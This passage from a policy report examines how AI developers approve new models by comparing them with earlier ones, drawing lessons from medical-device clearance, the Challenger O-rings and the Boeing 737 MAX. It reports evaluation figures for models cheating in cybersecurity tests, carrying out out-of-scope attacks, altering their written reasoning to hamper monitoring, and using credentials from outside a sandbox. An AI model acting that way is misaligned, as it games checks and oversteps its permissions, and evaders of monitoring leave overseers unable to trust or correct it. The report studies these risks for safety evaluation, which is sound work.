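The developer should measure the anchor especially carefully, because an error in its score affects every later comparison, as an error in the first drug's result did in the simulations. Using 50,000 prompts instead of 4,900 reduces the uncertainty in a measured rate of 1% from about ±0.28 percentage points to about ±0.09.

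*A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine drug trials, similarly recommends basing margins at least partly on the reference drug's original placebo trials. It points out that comparing drug C with drug B doesn't check the benefit that drug A originally showed against a placebo.

Some existing AI rules already work like a fixed anchor. For example, Anthropic has promised to keep its classifiers at least as robust as the first version. The EU Code would have the same effect if it is read to mean that a model released under the exemption can't serve as the reference for the next one.

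#### A cumulative budget

A cumulative budget limits how much the model can worsen in total on each hazard since the last full assessment. If the budget is 0.5 points and one release uses 0.3, later releases share the remaining 0.2. This forces the developer to decide which improvements are worth a loss of safety.

To measure how much of its budget it has used, the developer should compare the last model directly with the first rather than add up the results of successive tests. If it counts only the apparent regressions, chance alone will use up the budget. With 4,900 prompts per model, twelve equally safe releases would appear to use about 0.96 points. Counting improvements as well removes this bias, but the errors still accumulate. If the developer runs both models afresh for each comparison, the sum of twelve differences has a standard error of about 0.7 points, compared with 0.2 for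 the direct comparison.

The most practical budget therefore measures total regression against a fixed anchor. A simple tally is more useful for changes that tests can't easily measure, such as safeguards the developer has relaxed or new tools it has given the model.

#### A shrinking margin

If the margin halves after each release, the total regression cannot exceed twice the first margin, however many releases follow. The developer doesn't have to keep an old model running, but the number of test prompts needed quadruples with each release, reaching about 20 million per model by the sixth. A shrinking margin is therefore practical only for a short series of releases.

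#### A full reassessment

In a full reassessment, the developer compares the current model with the absolute limit instead of with another model. The developer can also check assumptions that every comparison inherited from the first assessment. But a full reassessment takes much longer than a comparison, so a developer that launches a model every few weeks would probably have to delay some releases.

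A rule that requires reassessment after a set number of releases is easy to check, but a developer can postpone reassessment by combining several changes in one release. A rule based on the amount of change avoids this, but needs a good measure of change. Anthropic's former trigger, a fourfold increase in effective compute, would miss a small retune that made the model much more deceptive. A developer could use both rules and reassess whenever either applies.

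After each reassessment, the developer may also have to reduce its margin. If the limit is a failure rate of 2% and the reassessed model fails 1.8% of the time, the margin for the next release can be at most 0.2 percentage points.

### How does an anchor age?

The longer a developer keeps an anchor, the less useful the comparison is for judging current risks. An anchor from two years ago may not be able to use a browser or work for hours without help. Its rate of unauthorised actions would then be low partly because it could not do the task.

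Changes in the tests are easier to deal with, because the developer can run the anchor model on the changed tests if it has kept the model and the software needed to run it.

Attackers' progress can also make a comparison misleading. Suppose the anchor complied with 1% of dangerous requests when the developer accepted it, and the limit was 2%. New jailbreaks then raise the anchor's rate to 4%, and a new model complies with 4.2%. The new model is within 0.5 percentage points of the anchor, but both exceed the limit. The developer should therefore check the anchor against the limit whenever its score changes, and stop using it as a baseline if it no longer passes.

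Drug trials have a similar problem. *The ABC of non-inferiority margin setting* warns that a drug's advantage over a placebo may be smaller today than when researchers last measured it. An old placebo trial is then a poor guide to how much less effective a new drug can acceptably be.

A developer can replace an ageing anchor with a newer model that has passed a full assessment. The developer should test both models on the same day and record the difference. Otherwise, successive anchors could drift just as successive releases can. The absolute limit should stay the same or become stricter, so that a worse anchor doesn't loosen the standard.

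Another option is to test the whole series of releases together. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* describes a design for finding the shortest effective course of treatment. The design avoids bio-creep by comparing all the durations in one trial, instead of repeatedly adopting a shorter one as the new standard. Once a year, an AI developer could similarly run every release since the last full assessment on the same prompts, with the same tools and grader.

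### Drift across successive AI models

Four of the test results described earlier cover three successive models each.

| Behaviour | Models | Rates |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating in AISI's cybersecurity tests | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.1%, 11.4%, 12.6% |
| Completing out-of-scope attacks in AISI's simulations | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra | 0%, 6.3%, 29.2% |
| Altering written reasoning when told to | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra | 1.7%, 16.1%, 60.9% |
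| Using files or credentials from outside Anthropic's sandbox | Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.2 | 39%, 21%, 3.1% |

Two of the rates rose sharply, one fell sharply, and the cheating rate shows no clear trend. An ordinary comparison with the predecessor would reveal the sharp rises, so they are not creep. The third row measures an ability that makes models harder to monitor, rather than a tendency to misbehave.

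Slow drift would look more like the cheating results, where the differences could be due to chance. AISI would need about 1,850 runs of the first and last models to detect a rise of 10% per release over two updates, from a starting rate of 14.1%. A series of three models is also too short to show what happens over twelve releases.

A developer should not rely on a fixed baseline alone, as the Mythos results show. If Mythos 5 were the only baseline, a later version could return to using outside files or credentials in 39% of scenarios and still count as no worse.

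## What happened where products were approved by comparison?

Engineers and regulators in other fields have relied on comparison for decades, and official inquiries have examined some of the worst results. The argument failed for a different reason in each of these three cases. US medical devices reached patients because they resembled older devices. NASA kept launching the Space Shuttle because damaged seals had held on earlier flights. Boeing had the 737 MAX certified as a change to an aircraft from 1967.

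### Medical devices and "substantial equivalence"

Most medical devices reach the US market under section 510(k) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology differs, the device must also be as safe and effective as the predicate and raise no different questions of safety. Congress meant high-risk devices to go through premarket approval instead, which requires clinical data.

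The predicate may itself have entered the market by comparison with an older device. These chains end with devices sold before 1976, when Congress set up the system as a "short-term expedient" while the FDA sorted existing devices by risk, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011). Nobody had systematically assessed those original devices for safety.

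#### A metal-on-metal hip

The FDA cleared the DePuy ASR XL, a hip implant in which a metal ball moves in a metal cup, in July 2008 without a clinical study. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces its ancestry through 95 devices and more than five decades, back to three hip implants from before 1976. Manufacturers had discontinued all three long before 2008 because patients who received them needed repeat surgery much more often than patients with other hip implants (RAPS, *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers*, 2013).

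By 2010, about 13% of ASR XL patients in England and Wales had needed repeat surgery within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the implant worldwide that year.

The assumption that the baseline was acceptable was false in this case. The hip implants at the start of the chain of comparisons had a bad record, but the law didn't make that a reason to refuse later devices. A device that its maker has voluntarily recalled can still serve as a predicate, unless the FDA has formally removed it from the market or a court has ruled against it.

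The claim that the new hip was no worse was also poorly supported. The ASR XL's surface, metal-on-metal joint and large ball all came from earlier devices, but no earlier device had combined all three. Ardaugh and colleagues call this a "split predicate". French railway rules deal with the same problem by requiring an applicant that uses several reference systems to examine the interfaces between the parts.

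A fairly small trial, with about 90 patients per group, could have exposed the defect. That is enough to tell a 13% rate of repeat surgery from a 3% rate with 80% power and a one-sided error of 5%, but researchers would have had to follow the patients for five years. The difference was evident after nine months in Australia's national registry, which covers far more patients.

#### Mesh for a different part of the body

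Surgeons have used transvaginal mesh to support pelvic organs that have dropped out of place. *Trials of transvaginal mesh devices for pelvic organ prolapse* (Heneghan, Goldacre and colleagues, 2017) found 61 devices whose clearance ultimately relied on two products, the Mersilene Mesh and the ProteGen Sling. It found no clinical trial evidence for any of the 61 at the time of clearance. The first randomised trials appeared a median of five years later, and in one case 14 years later.

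The ProteGen Sling had itself used Mersilene as its predicate. Mersilene was a hernia mesh that nobody had tested in the pelvic floor, according to *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair*. The premise that the use had not changed failed near the start of the chain, and the error carried through to every later device. Even an excellent record in hernia repair would have been little evidence of how Mersilene would perform in a different part of the body. Serious complications followed, including infections and mesh that wore through tissue or perforated organs.

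In 2012, the FDA ordered manufacturers to study their mesh products. Heneghan and colleagues reviewed 119 of these orders and found that by March 2017, manufacturers had stopped selling the device in 79 cases and changed its stated use in 26. Only seven studies were under way, and none had reported results. Withdrawal protected future patients, but those who already had a mesh implant never learned how its benefits compared with its harms.

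#### The chains behind AI devices

AI-based medical devices use the same route. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) lists 168 that the FDA authorised in 2024, 159 of them under section 510(k). The median predicate had been on the market for 2.2 years, so a little over half would have been old enough to meet the French railway requirement of two years in service.

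About a third of the predicates contained no machine learning. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) found a similar share among chains for devices cleared between 2019 and 2021. It also found that the task often changed along the chain, especially in radiology, so a program that outlines an organ could become the predicate for one that looks for tumours. This is the same problem as with mesh. Only a few of the recalls the review found might have involved the AI components. That is mildly reassuring, but the devices were new, and recalls depend on somebody noticing and reporting a fault.

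Direct evidence that AI medical devices benefit patients is rare. Of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the FDA, researchers found only three that had been tested for whether they improve patients' health, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*.

#### The Institute of Medicine's verdict and the defence of the route

The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, to review the 510(k) route. In 2011 the institute concluded that the route could not become a test of safety and effectiveness as long as the standard was equivalence to any previously cleared device, and it recommended replacing the route. FDAnews' *IOM* (2011) reported that the FDA and the industry disagreed.

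The committee saw no public-health crisis, and it accepted that long use of the older devices gave some confidence in them. But it objected that nobody had the information to say how safe the cleared devices were.

The best defence of the 510(k) route comes from recall figures. Nearly all devices come through 510(k), so the fact that nearly all recalled devices did too, which critics often point out, doesn't show that the route is riskier. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) gives the figures needed to calculate recall rates, namely how many devices entered the market through each route between 2008 and 2017.

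| Route | Devices | Recalled by the end of 2019 | Subject to a Class I recall, the most serious kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 28,246 | 3,012 (10.7%) | 216 (0.8%) |
| Premarket approval | 310 | 84 (27.1%) | 16 (5.2%) |

Devices with full approval were more likely to be recalled than 510(k) devices, even after Dubin and colleagues allowed for time on the market. The FDA reserves full approval for the riskiest devices, such as pacemakers, and watches them more closely afterwards, so the difference doesn't mean that comparison produces safer devices. But around nine in ten 510(k) devices in the table went without a recall for between two and 12 years.

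Recalls are also a crude measure of harm. The ASR hip led to settlements of more than $4 billion, yet its recall was only Class II, according to the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. A count of only Class I recalls would leave it out.

Comparisons *within* the 510(k) route are more informative because they concern the baseline. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023) found that devices with a predicate that had been through a Class I recall were 6.4 times as likely to have one themselves as matched devices without such a predicate. *Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart et al.), which covered 35,176 devices, found that recalls were more common when a device cited more predicates and less common when its newest predicate was older. Both studies are observational, so the kinds of device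 involved may explain part of the effect. But the pattern fits the hip's history and suggests a regulator could make the route safer by being stricter about which baselines it accepts.

Pinar Karaca-Mandic, one of the researchers behind the larger study, still defends the route. In Medical Xpress' *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls* (2023), she says it "energizes innovation and competition" and that the FDA could supplement it with more guidance. The Institute of Medicine had found too little information to tell whether the route helps or hinders innovation.

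#### Reforms to date

Congress and the FDA have kept the equivalence test and added to it. In 2016, the FDA moved transvaginal mesh for prolapse into the high-risk class and began to require full approval for metal-on-metal hips. Citeline's *It's Raining Guidance Docs* describes a newer option that lets manufacturers of certain familiar devices meet set performance criteria. This option is closer to the French preference for recognised standards over a single reference system.

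Efforts to reform how manufacturers choose predicates have stalled. In September 2023, the FDA published draft guidance on this choice, along with drafts on clinical data and implants (*CDRH's New Draft Guidances to Continue to Modernize the 510(k) Program*, 2023). In December 2025, the manufacturer Abbott asked the agency to withdraw all three drafts (RAPS, 2025), and in early 2026 the FDA still listed the predicate guidance as "under construction".

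A reform for software is more directly relevant to frequent updates. Under a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer of an AI device tells the FDA in advance which changes it expects to make and how it will test them. It can then release updates that fall within the plan without a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The manufacturer must therefore choose its tests before it sees the results. Only 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 had such a plan.

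### The Space Shuttle's O-rings

On 28 January 1986, the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two solid rocket boosters. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, should have sealed that joint. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident for the US president, titled one chapter of its June 1986 report "An Accident Rooted in History".

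The design allowed for no erosion of the rings. On the second Shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring that was 0.28 inches thick. The flight was otherwise a success. In late 1982, NASA acknowledged that the backup ring might not work if the primary failed, and a few months later it waived its requirement for a reliable backup.

More erosion appeared in February 1984. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, calculated that gas could burn at most 0.090 inches into a ring, and a laboratory test suggested that a ring missing slightly more than that would still seal. They recommended going ahead with the next flight and accepting some erosion. In April 1985, a primary ring in a different joint, at the nozzle, lost 0.171 inches and never sealed. The gas reached the backup ring, which held. NASA then imposed a formal launch constraint, which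 its booster manager waived for each flight that followed.

Each time, the case for the next launch was that it would be no worse than flights that had come back safely. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, criticized this reasoning in an appendix, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986). He wrote that the rings were not designed to erode, so erosion was a clue that something was wrong and nobody could infer safety from it. Officials had claimed a safety factor of three because the gas had burned only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring would fail. Feynman replied that if a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under a load it should have carried undamaged, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it hasn't collapsed.

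The assumption that the baseline was acceptable failed again, but for a different reason than with the hip. The hip's predecessors had a poor record that the law did not take into account. People judged the Shuttle's earlier flights by their survival, even though those flights had a poor record of meeting the requirement that the rings stay intact. After each flight that survived, people loosened the standard for the next. As with the Nimrod, they treated the absence of a disaster as if it were a safety assessment.

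A run of flights without a loss was weak evidence of safety in any case. By the rule of three, 24 such flights are compatible with a true loss rate as high as one in eight. Feynman found that estimates of the risk ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers, and the flight record could not have shown which was right.

Conditions also changed for the last flight. The air temperature at launch was 36°F (2°C), 15 degrees Fahrenheit colder than at any earlier launch, and cold rubber is slow to seal a gap. The night before, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching, but their managers overruled them. In their discussion, they had compared the temperatures only of flights with damaged rings, which showed no clear pattern because some damage had occurred in warm weather. The commission added the flights without damage. Rings had been damaged on three of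 the 20 flights at 66°F or above, and on all four at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of finding damage on all four of the coldest flights would have been about 1 in 300.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both crashes happened within two years of the model's first commercial flight. Under French railway rules, the 737 MAX would not yet have been in service long enough to be a reference for anything else.

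US regulators first certified the 737 in 1967, and Boeing got the 737 MAX certified in 2017 as an amendment to the same certificate. Under the changed product rule, an applicant must show that the changed parts of an aircraft, and the areas they affect, meet current requirements, with some exceptions, but can leave the rest under older ones. This is a comparison argument written into law, and it had worked reasonably well before the MAX. The previous generation of the 737 was also certified through an amendment, and it has a good safety record.

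The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. Boeing first designed it for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, then extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In both crashes that sensor's reading was wrong, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly.

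The *Joint Authorities Technical Review* (2019), by specialists from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and nine other aviation authorities, examined how this passed certification. It found that the changed product rule worked for discrete changes but didn't adequately address their cumulative effects, the integration of systems, or how pilots would respond. The documents Boeing submitted covered different pieces of MCAS, but none evaluated it as a complete function. The FAA knew too little about the system to judge Boeing's plans independently.

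A list of separate changes can miss how parts of an aircraft interact, as two examples from the 737 MAX show. On earlier 737s, a pilot who pulled back on the control column cut off any electric command that was pushing the nose down. MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling back, so on the MAX this safeguard didn't stop it. The safety assessment also assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted MCAS command, but a faulty sensor set off several other warnings at the same time. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that Boeing's simulator tests had triggered the MCAS movement without simulating the sensor failure that could cause it, so the test pilots never faced those warnings together.

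The false premise was that the 737 MAX was no worse than the older 737. The older 737 was an acceptable baseline by the standards of its day, and airlines used the MAX for the same work.

The technical review recommended that regulators judge how every change affects the whole aircraft, including its pilots and maintenance crews, and set criteria for when an old design can no longer support modern safety requirements. Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, signed in December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The Act also required the FAA to re-examine the assumptions behind amended certificates and work with foreign regulators on the rules for them.

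The Act left certification by amendment in place, but set a deadline of December 2022, after which new airliners would need a modern crew-alerting system. The MAX had been exempt from this requirement. When two further versions of the MAX were going to miss the deadline, Congress lifted it for them and instead required other safety improvements across the MAX fleet.

### How far do these cases apply to AI models?

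| Case | Baseline | Premise that failed | What would have exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal-on-metal hip | A chain of 95 devices back to discontinued hips | The baseline was acceptable | The repeat-surgery record of the original hips |
| Transvaginal mesh | A hernia mesh | The use had not changed | A trial in the pelvic floor |
| Shuttle O-rings | Earlier flights that survived with eroded rings | The baseline was acceptable | Holding to the original standard of no erosion |
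| Boeing 737 MAX | Earlier versions of the 737 | The new version was no worse | A test of the whole aircraft and its crew with a failed sensor |

These cases are evidence of how comparison arguments fail, but they can't show how often, because investigators study crashes and recalls rather than amended aircraft that flew safely for 20 years. Judging comparison by the table alone would repeat the error of the night before *Challenger*'s launch, when the discussion left out the flights without damage. Only the medical device studies report how many products were cleared in total, and most of those devices were never recalled.

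AI developers release new versions much faster. The hip's chain of 95 devices took more than 50 years to build up. At one launch every 22 days, Anthropic would produce a chain that long in under six years. If a bad model took nine months to detect, as a bad hip does in a registry, the developer would already have replaced it several times, and small losses between versions would have had many more chances to add up.

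An AI model is usually easier to withdraw than a medical implant. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the earlier GPT-4o, whereas a patient with a failed hip implant needs another operation. But a developer can't withdraw a model whose parameters it has published for anyone to download.

AI developers can also test more easily than NASA, which could not run thousands of Shuttle launches in cold weather. A developer can send 5,000 requests to both the old and new versions of a model in an afternoon.

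AI developers are at their greatest disadvantage in understanding how their product works. Thiokol's engineers could take a booster apart after a flight, measure the O-ring erosion to a thousandth of an inch and explain roughly how it happened, and they still misjudged what the next flight would do. Boeing's engineers had written the rules that MCAS followed. An AI developer can count how often a model exceeds its authority without being able to say why, so it has less basis for predicting what will happen when conditions change. Suppose a model oversteps in 4 of every 1,000 test tasks and causes no damage, because the tests run in a sandbox. If the developer accepts a successor because it also oversteps in 4 of every 1,000, it is treating those harmless violations much as NASA treated the eroded O-rings.
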